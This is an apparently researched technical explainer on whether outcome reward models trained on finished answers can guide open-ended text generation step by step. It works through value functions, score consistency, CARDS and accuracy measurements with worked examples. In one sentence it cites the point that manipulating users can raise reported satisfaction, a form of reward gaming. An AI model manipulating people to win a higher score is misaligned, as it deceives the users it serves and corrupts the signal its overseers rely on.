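# Outcome reward models as step-by-step guides in open-ended text generation

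## Reward models, and writing a text step by step

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and to choose among candidate texts while a chatbot is writing. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels or preferences for finished answers and returns one score for the whole answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step of an answer, given the prompt and the steps before it.

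Developers who work on mathematics can choose between ORMs and PRMs. In open-ended generation, where there is no single correct answer to check against (advice, dialogue, summaries, stories), ORMs are plentiful and PRMs are rare. Some developers therefore use an ORM to score a partly written answer and decide what to do next based on the score. The ORM learned from finished answers, so it isn't clear how much its score means for an unfinished one.

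### How a scorer intervenes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token from that distribution or takes the most likely one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process never deletes text, so a bad paragraph remains even if the model adds a correction later.

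The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N, which leaves this loop unchanged. The model writes N complete answers, and the software returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this at OpenAI with 100 solutions per problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The method works but wastes computation, because the model finishes 99 solutions that will be discarded, including those that went wrong in the first line.

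Stepwise methods score the text while the model is still writing it. A step is a piece of text that the software scores and then keeps or drops as a unit. It can be a single token, a fixed block of tokens, a sentence or a paragraph. The partial response is everything from the first token to the end of the current step. In one method, the model writes several candidates for the next step and the software keeps the best. Another method, beam search, keeps several partial responses, drops the weak ones after each step and continues each strong one in several ways.

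The software can also work with a single candidate and accept or reject it. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes one such method, usually called RSD. A small draft model proposes a step, which ends at the first blank line, and a reward model scores it. If the score reaches a threshold, the step stays; if not, a larger target model rewrites it. The scores therefore have to be meaningful in absolute terms, whereas picking the best of several candidates only requires scores that rank them correctly.

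Scoring takes little compute compared with writing. On one set of competition mathematics problems, solutions averaged 18 steps, so the reward model ran about 18 times per question. The RSD paper likens this to the compute needed to generate 18 tokens.

### Two kinds of outcome reward model

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define an ORM as a function that maps a problem and a complete response to a reward. Two rather different objects fit that definition.

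One kind of outcome reward model is the correctness verifier used in mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict the mark. The model outputs a number r between 0 and 1, and the training loss is −log r when the solution is right and −log(1 − r) when it is wrong. One can read r as a probability, so r = 0.9 should mean that about nine in ten solutions with that score are correct. The labels have a known flaw, since a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as right.

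The other is the preference model of open-ended tasks. There is no answer key, so raters look at two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design: a small linear layer on top of a language model turns its final internal state into one number. This number has no floor and no ceiling. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which makes the score difference between two answers predict which one people prefer:

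loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer people preferred, y⁻ the one they rejected, and r the score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ of the score difference is the predicted probability that people prefer y⁺.

Suppose a user asks how to request a day off at short notice. Answer A gives a message that is ready to send, and answer B lectures the user about planning ahead. Raters prefer A. The model scores A at 1.2 and B at −0.3, a difference of 1.5. The predicted probability that raters prefer A is therefore σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −1.5, the predicted probability about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Training would then push the scores strongly towards the right order.

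Adding 10 to both scores gives A 11.2 and B 9.7, but the difference is still 1.5 and the loss is still 0.20. Subtracting 5 from the original scores instead puts both below zero, and the loss is again unchanged. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it doesn't determine their overall level. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, that level may also vary from one prompt to the next. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) deals with part of this by shifting the scores so that answers written by human labellers average 0. A score of 0 then means "about as good as a labeller's answer, on average", but it may not mean this in another developer's model.

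The pairs don't have to come from raters. To train a reward model for writing tasks, *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) took requests that listed several requirements and deleted some of those requirements to produce the rejected answer. It trained the model on these pairs with the same loss. The model is still an ORM because both answers in each pair are whole responses.

### "Is this step good?" and "will this end well?"

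A PRM returns a separate number for each step, and the meaning of that number depends on the labels. Liu and colleagues distinguish correctness labels, which record whether the step itself is sound, from value labels, which record how likely the step is to lead to a correct final answer. Value labels can be generalised to any final score by using the value function, which is the expected final score if a given model finishes the partial response. One can estimate it by having that model finish the same partial response many times and averaging the scores.

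A step can be good in itself and still have a low value. Suppose a user wants a letter of at most 150 words asking a landlord to return a deposit, and the model's first paragraph is a clear, courteous history of the tenancy that runs to 130 words. The paragraph reads well, but it leaves only 20 words for the request. A model that tends to write long sign-offs will either exceed the limit or leave out the request, so the paragraph's value is low. Its value would be much higher if a terser model finished the letter ("Please return the £900 by 1 June"), because value depends on both the text so far and the model that completes it.

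In mathematics this gap is small. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained an ORM to predict after every step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. They guess that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They also warn against generalising, because wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to the right answer, while in other domains bad behaviour can help the outcome. Their example is manipulation that raises reported user satisfaction.

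A second reason for caution about applying this result to writing is that the mathematical ORMs in this line of work were trained to score unfinished text. Cobbe and colleagues trained their default verifier, which they describe as a token-level value function, to make a prediction after each token. They found that it eventually outperformed a version that judged only complete solutions. A standard preference model, which the literature also calls an ORM, gets one training signal per finished answer and is not trained to score partial ones.

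Even in mathematics, it is hard to judge a step without seeing what follows. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, note that some steps, such as an odd detour that later reasoning uses, prove useful only in hindsight. In their analysis, a PRM misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases without access to the later steps, and in 15.7% with access. But if the PRM needs those steps to guide live writing, a model must complete every candidate before the PRM can score it.

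### Why process reward models grew up in mathematics

Labellers have something definite to look for in a mathematical step. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step that was either incorrect or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) scaled up human labelling at OpenAI and released about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Software can also label steps without human judgement of the steps, by having a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often the final answer matches the answer key.

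The early comparisons of outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) all come from mathematics. Uesato and colleagues used each kind to choose among 96 solutions to each school word problem and found nearly a tie, with 14.8% of final answers wrong for the ORM and 14.1% for the PRM. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more step labels, and found a clear gap. Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM picked a correct one 78.2% of the time and their ORM 72.4%. They added that nobody knew how well this result would generalize beyond mathematics.

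Steps in open-ended text are much harder to label. For example, a labeller would struggle to identify the first mistake in a condolence letter. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Long Horizon* that a segment of a long document can take many valid forms and has no unique correct label. Human judgement is of limited help because, according to *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), people who rate creative writing often disagree with one another. With the automatic method, a developer can still have a model finish a story twenty times from a given paragraph, but there is no answer key to check the endings against. An ORM would have to grade them, and its mistakes would carry over into the step labels.

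### What developers can find in late 2026

The RSD paper, from early 2025, reports no known PRM for general-domain text but many ORMs for open-ended generation, and so it tries an ORM instead. The claim about PRMs was a little too strong even then, because trained scorers for unfinished general text are few but do exist. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) mentions Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 method that trained with segment-level feedback on relevance, factual accuracy and completeness.

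Process reward models (PRMs) for open-ended writing are still few. Liu and colleagues, whose survey runs into 2026, list eight representative PRMs for text. Seven cover mathematics, two of them along with science or commonsense questions, and the eighth covers language-model agents. The outcome models in the same table include several for general use and one whose listed domains include writing. The newest PRM work also stays close to mathematics. Zhang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, trained on mathematics data. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) reports that existing PRMs mostly came from mathematics or general reasoning, and describes a new one trained to score steps in software testing.

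Reward models that can score unfinished work are almost as scarce for ordinary programming, although there one can at least run the result. For *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026), researchers searched in September 2026 for open code reward models that could score unfinished programs. They found mostly outcome models. They also found two step-level models, but neither had a declared licence, and they used neither.

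Cheaper training may change this. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports step scorers that were trained without step labels and performed competitively with scorers trained on expert annotations. But the method relies on a language model that can make meaningful judgements of correctness, and such judgements are hard to get for a story or a piece of advice.

The bigger change is that a strong general model, prompted with a list of criteria, can now grade a paragraph directly. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade each paragraph of a long report from 0 to 5 on fit with the outline, coherence with the earlier text and relevance to the question. Training on the average of these grades raised the overall score of one 32-billion-parameter model from 35.85 to 38.84 and beat training on a single grade per document. The same Gemini judge supplied both the rewards and the test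 scores, but this is less worrying because the ranking of the methods held up under a different judge. *POLARIS* (2026) also replaces a trained reward model with a prompted judge, for long stories, but it uses the judge's grades for training and not to steer the text during generation. *R2-Write* (2026) rewards individual steps in open-ended writing, but these steps are passages of reflection and revision in the model's preliminary thinking, not parts of the answer itself.

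A developer could call such a judge after every paragraph a chatbot writes, but waiting for it to write out its reasons would slow down every step. A preference ORM is free to download and needs only one quick pass per step. It is not especially reliable on long texts, since *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that current reward models do markedly worse on them than their overall results suggest. Still, it is usually what is available for low-cost, step-by-step guidance in general writing.

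## What a whole-answer score means on unfinished text

An outcome reward model (ORM) can score an unfinished answer, but its usual training doesn't guarantee that this score is related to how good the finished answer will be. Arguments that the two are related depend on assumptions about the network, where the software cuts the text, or the scores themselves.

### Training leaves partial scores free

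In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved that an ORM trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on finished answers can give a partial response any score. For any real number v, some ORM fits the training data equally well and gives that partial response a score of v.

The loss compares r(x, y⁺) with r(x, y⁻), which are both scores of finished answers. Suppose a developer changes a perfectly trained ORM's score for one half-written letter from 2 to −50 and leaves the scores of all finished answers alone. The loss stays the same, so training doesn't favor either version.

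The published proof counts equations and unknowns. It splits a score into one contribution per token, so that the score of a partial response is the sum of the contributions so far:

r(x, y₁…yᵢ) = c₁ + c₂ + … + cᵢ

Training constrains only the total score for a finished answer. If a four-token answer scores 1.2, the tokens' contributions must sum to 1.2, but many combinations do. If each token contributes 0.3, the partial scores climb steadily through 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If the tokens contribute 5, −9, 2 and 3.2, the partial scores are 5, −4 and −2 before the final 1.2, though both versions rank finished answers identically.

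In the extreme case, every contribution is 0 until the last token, which carries the whole score. Rashid and colleagues use this case against ARGS, a method that picks each token by adding a multiple of the ORM's score to the language model's own log-probability:

log π(next token) + β · r(x, text so far plus that token)

Here π is the language model's probability and β sets how much the ORM counts. If r is 0 for every partial response, the second term is 0 and the model writes exactly as it would without an ORM until the final token. Reinforcement learning on the same final scores would generally change the probabilities at every position. Selecting among candidates by score doesn't help either, because they all tie at 0. A rule that accepts steps scoring at or above a threshold would accept every step if the threshold were 0 and none if it were 0.1.

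### Why real scores are not arbitrary

The theorem treats an ORM as a table in which each text's score can change independently. A real ORM is a neural network that uses the same weights to score every text. Developers build it by adding a small scoring layer to a language model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, so it already represents grammar, topic and tone before it is trained on preference pairs. If that training lowers the scores of rude finished answers, it very probably lowers the scores of rude unfinished ones too.

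The architecture also makes a partial score easy to compute. Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that, in the usual design, the network's internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The scoring layer can therefore compute a score from the state partway through an answer, just as it does from the state at the end.

This reply makes the all-zero scorer implausible, but it doesn't show that partial scores measure the right thing. A smooth network gives similar texts similar scores, and the finished text most similar to a partial response is often an answer that stops too soon. The natural guess is that an ORM scores a partial response roughly as if the writer had stopped there. That "stop-now" score is not arbitrary, but it may still be a poor forecast of the finished response's score.

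In the setup Nikulkov describes, every training example ends with an end-of-answer marker, and the loss uses only the score at that position. The network can therefore do much of its evaluation there, leaving earlier states in a form that the scoring layer handles poorly. To score a partial response, a developer can either append the marker, which presents the text as a finished answer, or leave it out and use the score from a position that the loss didn't cover.

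Measurements don't settle the dispute. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that scores for partial answers correlate strongly with final scores, while Nikulkov finds that ordinary ORMs perform mostly near chance when comparing half-finished answers.

### Reading the score as a value function

If partial scores behaved like a value function, a developer could rely on them. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), value is the ideal guide when the search commits to a single partial response and returns one completion drawn from it.

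Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, claim that an ordinary ORM comes close to a value function if the software cuts the text in the right places. Their method, CARDS, writes an answer in short segments and scores the partial response after each one. A segment ends where the language model becomes unsure of the next token, which CARDS measures by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Language models tend to be confident inside a phrase and less so at the start of a new one, so the cuts should fall at semantically complete points. At these points, Li and colleagues argue,

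r(x, y₁…yₜ) ≈ V(x, y₁…yₜ)

where V is the average final score over the completions that the base model, the one doing the writing, would produce. They give two reasons. Developers usually make an ORM by fine-tuning the base model, and in their tests the scores at these points tracked final scores better than scores at fixed lengths did. They also note that their assumption is weaker than that of token-by-token methods, which need accurate scores after every token.

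But tracking the final score is much less than equalling its average. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the model can write only three answers:

- A: "Blot the stain, then soak it in cold water and detergent." Final score 3.
- B: "Take the shirt to a dry cleaner today." Final score 1.
- C: "Blot the stain, then iron the shirt dry." Final score −1, because heat can set the stain.

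After the opening "Blot the stain, then", the model writes A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time. The value of this opening is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.6. The opening "Take the shirt to" always leads to B, so its value is 1. An ORM that acted as a value function would have to return 0.6 and 1 for these two openings.

The value of unfinished text also depends on the model that finishes it, as in the example of the letter to a landlord. The ORM receives only the prompt and the text, so it can't account for which model that is. Stepwise selection adds to the problem because the rest of the answer comes from the base model plus a procedure that discards low-scoring steps.

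A value function's score before a step also equals the average of its scores after the step, weighted by how likely the model is to write each version of the step. Over many answers from the same model, the average score should therefore be the same at the beginning, middle and end. But in Li and colleagues' data on randomly generated answers, longer partial responses generally scored higher, and CARDS raises its acceptance threshold as the text grows to allow for this. If scores typically climb from 2 to 6 over an answer, the early 2 looks more like the score of a very short answer than a forecast of the 6. Such an ORM could still rank candidates of equal length well.

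The same averaging rule limits how much a value can change when a likely token appears. Suppose the next token has a probability of 95%, and the value after it is 4 points higher than the average value after the alternatives. If that token appears, the value rises by only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, because the token already had 95% of the weight in the earlier average. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) applies a related idea by adding a training term that ordinary Bradley–Terry training lacks. The term keeps the scores of neighbouring partial responses closer together when the token between them is likely.

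Nikulkov shows what kind of training would produce a value. Suppose a scorer must give the blotting opening a single number f, and the loss is the squared distance from f to the final score. The average loss is

0.4 × (3 − f)² + 0.6 × (−1 − f)²

which is smallest at f = 0.6, exactly the value. This holds for any opening, since the mean always minimises the average squared error. A second result reaches the same place by working backwards from the end and fitting each partial score to the next one. Nikulkov trained ORMs with both terms, and even these only approximated a value function. The gap between final and partial score still correlated with the partial score, which means that the network wasn't using all the information in the text. The end marker also often brought a large jump. Nikulkov expects some jump there, because until the marker appears the answer could still go on to add something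 right or wrong.

There is also a gap in the derivation behind CARDS. The method tries to sample answers with probability proportional to π(y) · exp(r(x, y) / β), where a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. To do this exactly one segment at a time, it needs the average of exp(r / β) over completions, and not the average of r. Converted back to the scale of the scores, this is the "soft" value:

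soft value = β · log( average of exp(r / β) )

The exponential gives high-scoring completions far more weight. With β = 1, the blotting opening has a soft value of about 2.1, compared with 1 for the dry cleaner, even though the dry cleaner has the higher plain average. Li and colleagues define V as the plain average, but their derivation relies on a property of the soft version. An ORM can't equal both values when completions differ in quality.

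CARDS can still work despite these problems. In one test, a reward model with 3 billion parameters guided a language model with 7 billion, so the ORM can't have been a fine-tuned version of the model it guided. GPT-4 still rated the answers 5.48 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.49 for ARGS using the same reward model. CARDS seems to need an ORM that separates better segments from worse ones reasonably often, which is a much weaker requirement than approximating a value function.

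### Score consistency and its theorem

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, drop the requirement that a partial score should equal an average. They ask only that partial scores come in the same order as final ones. An ORM has score consistency if, for any two answers y and z to the same prompt x,

r(x, y) ≥ r(x, z) implies r(x, y₍<t₎) ≥ r(x, z₍<t₎) for every t

where y₍<t₎ is the first t − 1 tokens of y. If one answer is shorter, padding brings it to the same length. In words, when one finished answer scores at least as high as another, each of its openings must score at least as high as the other's opening of the same length.

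Their theorem is that under score consistency, greedy selection, which keeps the top-scoring candidate at each step, finds the answer with the highest final score. It applies whether a step is a token, a block or a sentence. The proof starts from the best answer, y*. Its final score is at least as high as any other answer's, so by score consistency each opening of y* scores at least as high as any other opening of the same length. Greedy selection therefore picks the first step of y*, then the second, and so on to the end.

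The three laundry answers show how strict the condition is. A scores at least as high as B, so A's opening, "Blot the stain, then", must score at least as high as B's, "Take the shirt to" (assuming both are the same length in tokens). But B scores at least as high as C, which also starts with "Blot the stain, then", so B's opening must score at least as high as the one A and C share. The two openings must therefore have the same score.

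Under score consistency, one opening can score strictly higher than another only if every answer that begins with the first beats every answer that begins with the second. A single bad ending to the first or a single good ending to the second is enough to rule that out. In open-ended writing, such as a letter or a story, nearly any opening can be finished well or badly, so nearly all openings of the same length would have to tie.

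The proof doesn't handle ties correctly. It shows that the best answer's opening scores *at least* as high as its rivals, but then assumes that it is the only winner. In the laundry case, the openings tie, so greedy selection may choose the dry-cleaner opening, after which it can no longer reach A. If all answers have the same length, even the all-zero scorer satisfies score consistency, because 0 ≥ 0 holds for every pair of openings, yet it gives no guidance until the last token.

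Replacing "at least as high" with "strictly higher" doesn't fix the definition. The blotting opening would then have to score both higher and lower than the dry-cleaner opening, so no ORM could satisfy the condition for these three answers. Breaking ties in favour of the best answer's opening would make the proof work, but it requires knowing which opening leads to the best answer, which the score was supposed to show. Keeping every tied opening would also work, but it would mean following almost all of them.

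If the partial score were instead the highest final score that any completion could reach, the blotting opening would get 3 and the dry-cleaner opening 1. Greedy selection over all possible next steps would then find A, and any tie for the highest partial score would be between openings that can all lead to a top-scoring answer. This score violates score consistency, because B scores higher than C but B's opening scores lower than C's. So score consistency isn't necessary for greedy selection to succeed, and without a tie-break it isn't sufficient either.

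| Meaning of the partial score | "Blot the stain, then" | "Take the shirt to" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score consistency | tied | tied | undecided |
| Average final score | 0.6 | 1 | dry cleaner |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 2.1 | 1 | blot |
| Best reachable final score | 3 | 1 | blot |

The best reachable score can be the wrong guide when the software will draw only one completion. If the model recommends ironing 60% of the time, the user is better off on average with the dry cleaner.

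The theorem also assumes that greedy selection compares every possible next step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and steps of 30 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴¹ of these. The block-by-block search that Xie and colleagues tested sampled eight 30-token continuations for each partial response it kept, so even a perfect scorer could not choose the best step unless it was among those samples.

Xie and colleagues don't treat the condition as sufficient in practice. They note that the highest-scoring answer may not be the one people want, and that the language models they used in place of human judges often disagreed with the condition on short openings. They propose training on pairs of unfinished texts, which pushes scores towards consistency but doesn't enforce it exactly.

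### When a slow start loses to a shallow one

The stop-now reading predicts a particular mistake. Some good openings make poor complete answers because their worth depends on what comes later. Suppose a user asks for a 600-word ghost story, and the model proposes two openings:

- Slow: "Mara washed four plates, dried them and put them back on the shelf. Then she called the children in from the garden."
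- Shallow: "A ghost haunted the old mill. One night it frightened Mara away, and she never went back."

Read as a complete answer, the slow opening isn't a ghost story, while the shallow one is a dull ghost story with a beginning and an end. Suppose the ORM scores the slow opening −0.8 and the shallow one 0.6, and the model then finishes each opening ten times. In many of the slow stories, the reader learns that only three people live in the house, which makes the fourth plate frightening. These stories average 2.4. The shallow opening's plot is already finished, so its continuations repeat themselves or start again, and they average 0.9. Selecting by partial score favors the shallow opening by 1.4 points but lowers the expected final score by 1.5 points.

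Cutting the text at semantically complete points wouldn't prevent this. Both sentences about Mara's plates are complete in meaning, but the rest of the story is missing. Most CARDS segments are no longer than 20 tokens, so the first cut would usually come well before any such payoff.

Clarifying questions and careful set-ups carry the same risk in advice. Li and colleagues print six replies to the question "Should you lease or buy a car?" with their ORM scores. One reply, which offers to ask a few questions and starts with the user's budget, scores 4.9. Four replies that give advice straight away score between 6.3 and 8.7. The ORM doesn't reward every self-contained reply, since a glib one about flexibility and cost got 4.5, the lowest of the six. These are all finished replies to one prompt, so they don't show how the ORM would score a clarifying question in the middle of an answer. But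 an ORM that scored replies similarly could easily rank the opening "That depends on how long you'll keep the car and how far you drive" below a quick generalisation about monthly payments, even if the model would have gone on to work through both cases.

A low score for a slow opening can be accurate. Nikulkov used one of the specially trained ORMs to score answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" For the reply "It is Rome", the score fell over the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome", but it ended lower than the score for the single word "Rome". This ORM gives direct answers higher final scores, so the early fall was a reasonable prediction of the final score. The ghost story is different because its slow opening leads to higher final scores from the same ORM.

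A developer can tell these cases apart by estimating each opening's value from sampled completions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* lists this as the alternative when learned value estimates are unreliable. It takes a lot of compute, since four candidates with eight completions each require 32 finished texts for a single step. Without such a check, a developer may drop an opening that has a good completion, because learned reward models generally can't rule that out.

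## How well the score of a partial text predicts the score of the finished one

An ORM that scores unfinished text will sometimes rank the better opening below the worse one. Its measured accuracy at ranking openings ranges from chance to nearly perfect. Much of that variation arises because researchers compared different things, and some of the highest figures give developers little information about choosing the next step.

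### Picking the preferred answer from its opening

The simplest test uses pairs of answers for which people have already chosen a winner. The tester cuts both answers to the same length and counts how often the ORM scores the preferred answer's opening higher:

agreement at length t = share of pairs with r(x, y⁺₍<t₎) > r(x, y⁻₍<t₎)

Xie and colleagues ran this test on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. Existing ORMs got 57% of pairs right at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens.

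They hold these figures to too strict a standard by comparing them with 100%, which is what score consistency would require. The labels record which answer people preferred, and no ORM matches those preferences on every pair, even when it scores finished answers. Suppose an ORM picks the preferred finished answer 70% of the time. If its partial scores always ranked the two answers in the same order as its final scores, its accuracy on partial answers would still be only 70%. An accuracy of 60% would then be halfway between chance (50%) and that limit.

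The figure at 5 tokens is also low because ties count as failures. A pair is a success only if the preferred opening scores strictly higher, so two replies that both start "I'm not sure what" count as a failure, although no scorer could separate them. If one pair in ten began identically, a success rate of 57% overall would mean 63% on the pairs whose openings differ.

Xie and colleagues used language models as stand-in judges, and the ORMs agreed with these judges on more than 65% of pairs at every length. The judges' choices matched the label on the finished answers less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. (A judge could declare a tie between identical openings, which probably explains the figure below 50%.) So the ORMs' scores were closer to a reader's opinion of the opening alone than to the verdict on the whole answer. This fits the stop-now reading, and it also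 suggests that very short openings often don't yet contain the difference that people cared about.

The gap between the two openings' scores grows as the text gets longer. UltraRM-13B, an ORM with 13 billion parameters, reached 63% of its largest average gap after 15 tokens, while a much smaller ORM built on the DeBERTa network needed 35 tokens to reach a similar share. A wide gap is weak evidence that the ranking is right, since agreement with the labels rose by only 3 points between 5 and 50 tokens. Xie and colleagues interpret a wide gap as confidence, but they measured the absolute difference, which doesn't show whether the right opening scored higher.

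Nikulkov ran a similar test in 2026 with newer models and also reported their accuracy on finished answers. He trained seven ordinary Bradley–Terry ORMs, six on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and one on Llama 3.1 8B. The data were 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, with a tenth held back for testing. The ORMs picked the preferred answer in 84% to 94% of pairs when the answers were finished, but in only 48% to 60% when the answers were scored halfway through. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 52.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Size helped, but accuracy still fell from 93.5% to 60.1% for the largest model.

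The partial scores were also unstable. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a partial score typically differed from the final one by 4.5 points (root mean square) and changed by 2.8 points from one token to the next. A 2.8-point difference between two finished answers would mean a predicted preference of 94% for the higher-scoring one, so cutting the text off one token earlier or later could easily reverse a ranking. The 32-billion-parameter model was steadier, with typical differences of 1.4 and 1.0 points.

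### The openings do contain a signal

The evidence suggests that the first half of an answer can show which answer is better, so these results probably have another explanation. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained small ORMs on the same Skywork collection after cutting off the end of every answer, then tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. Accuracy was 75.85% with training on whole answers, 75.88% with the first half, and 76.35% with the first 40%. It dropped noticeably only at 25%, to 69.92%. On another collection, training on the first half gave 72.16%, compared with 65.96% for whole answers.

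Qi and colleagues trained on openings and tested on RewardBench's full answers, the reverse of what a developer does when guiding steps, so their results don't show that an ordinary ORM can score openings well. The results do show that openings carry much of the preference signal in the data. Qi and colleagues also warn that this signal may be shallow, and that training on it can raise benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people want.

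*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. The researchers cut preferred and rejected answers at various lengths and had a model complete each opening several times. They then scored the completions with an ORM called ArmoRM to estimate each opening's value. Openings from preferred answers led to higher-scoring completions even when they were very short. The advantage grew with length, though more slowly for longer openings.

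Nikulkov provides the most direct comparison. When he added training on unfinished text to the same 32-billion-parameter base model, its accuracy at the midpoint rose from 60.1% to 88.9%. The unfinished text therefore contained predictive information, most of which the ORM could not use after ordinary training.

### Agreement with the ORM's own final score

Other researchers test without human labels whether a partial score predicts the same ORM's final score. They usually report Pearson's correlation and Kendall's τ. Pearson's correlation is 1 when final scores plotted against partial scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Kendall's τ is the share of answer pairs that are in the same order under both scores minus the share that are in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.42 means that (1 + 0.42) / 2 = 71% of pairs are in the same order.

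In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) describe a method that stops unpromising answers early, which relies on partial scores predicting final ones. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 1,000 answers to one prompt, which asked for the best way to hack into someone's bank account. An ORM based on Mistral-7B scored each answer after 256 tokens and again at the end, and the two scores were substantially correlated. The answer with the highest final score had a partial score of 2.92. Stopping every answer that scored below 2.92 after 256 tokens would have kept that answer and saved about 85.5% of the tokens. They acknowledge that this cutoff is only available in hindsight.

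The prompt also makes the final score easy to predict from a partial text. An answer that starts "Never, ever do this" is almost certainly a refusal, and one that starts by explaining how hackers begin is probably not. The opening therefore shows whether the answer is a refusal, which is the main thing the ORM rewards or penalizes. The score of a ghost story or a letter to a landlord depends much more on what comes later.

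Sun and colleagues then computed both statistics separately for each of 100 random prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. They plot the results as histograms and describe the correlations as positive, but report no average. They expect the strength of the relation to vary from prompt to prompt. An answer that ends before the cut has identical partial and final scores. If the calculation included such answers, they may have raised the figures.

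*Adaptive Blockwise Search* does print numbers. Llama-3.1-8B wrote answers to 50 HH-RLHF prompts, and a reward model scored them in blocks of 32 tokens.

| Text scored | Pearson | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order (if no ties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 (32 tokens) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 71% |
| After block 3 (96 tokens) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 92% |

The paper's figures are evidence about an ORM, although it calls its scorer a process reward model. The scorer is a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on general human preference data, including HH-RLHF, and Xie and colleagues list what appears to be the same model among their ORMs.

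The 0.97 comes from a relatively easy test. The paper's experiments on this dataset cap answers at 128 tokens, so at least three quarters of the text is already written after three blocks. Predicting the final score from the first block is harder, and there the ORM's partial and final scores disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs.

An agreement of 71% seems much better than the 57% to 60% that Xie and colleagues found on the same kind of data, but the two results are compatible. Suppose again that the ORM's final scores match human labels on 70% of pairs, and that its partial scores match its final scores on 71%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the partial scores match the labels when both steps are right or both are wrong:

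0.71 × 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.30 ≈ 0.58

That is 58%, within the range that they measured. The ORM's errors on finished answers account for much of the apparent difference.

The same calculation still gives poor results for the ORMs that Nikulkov tested. With a ceiling of 90.3% and a midpoint accuracy of 52.0%, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's partial scores would have agreed with its own final scores on only about 52% of pairs, or a τ of about 0.05. One likely cause is that he read the score in the middle of the answer, at a position never used in training. DeBERTa reads its whole input in both directions before it produces a score, so it processes a cut-off answer like any other short answer. Two ORMs that rank finished answers equally well may therefore differ greatly in how well they rank unfinished ones.

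### Correlation across prompts and within one prompt

Pooling answers to many prompts into one calculation can produce a high correlation between partial and final scores even when the ORM is useless for choosing among candidates. Some prompts draw higher scores than others, partly because Bradley–Terry training does not fix the overall score level for each prompt. That level affects both the partial and final scores, so they rise and fall together across prompts.

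Take two prompts with three answers each:

| Prompt | Answer | Partial score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake recipe | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Pancake recipe | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Pancake recipe | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Advice on a family quarrel | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Advice on a family quarrel | 5 | −3 | −4 |
| Advice on a family quarrel | 6 | −2 | −5 |

Pearson's correlation between partial and final scores is 0.98 across all six answers, but 0 within each prompt. The pooled correlation is high only because the recipe answers score higher than the quarrel answers. That difference doesn't help a developer choose among candidates, which all answer the same prompt. Choosing the highest partial score picks answer 3 for the recipe and answer 6 for the quarrel, and each has a final score one point below the best for its prompt.

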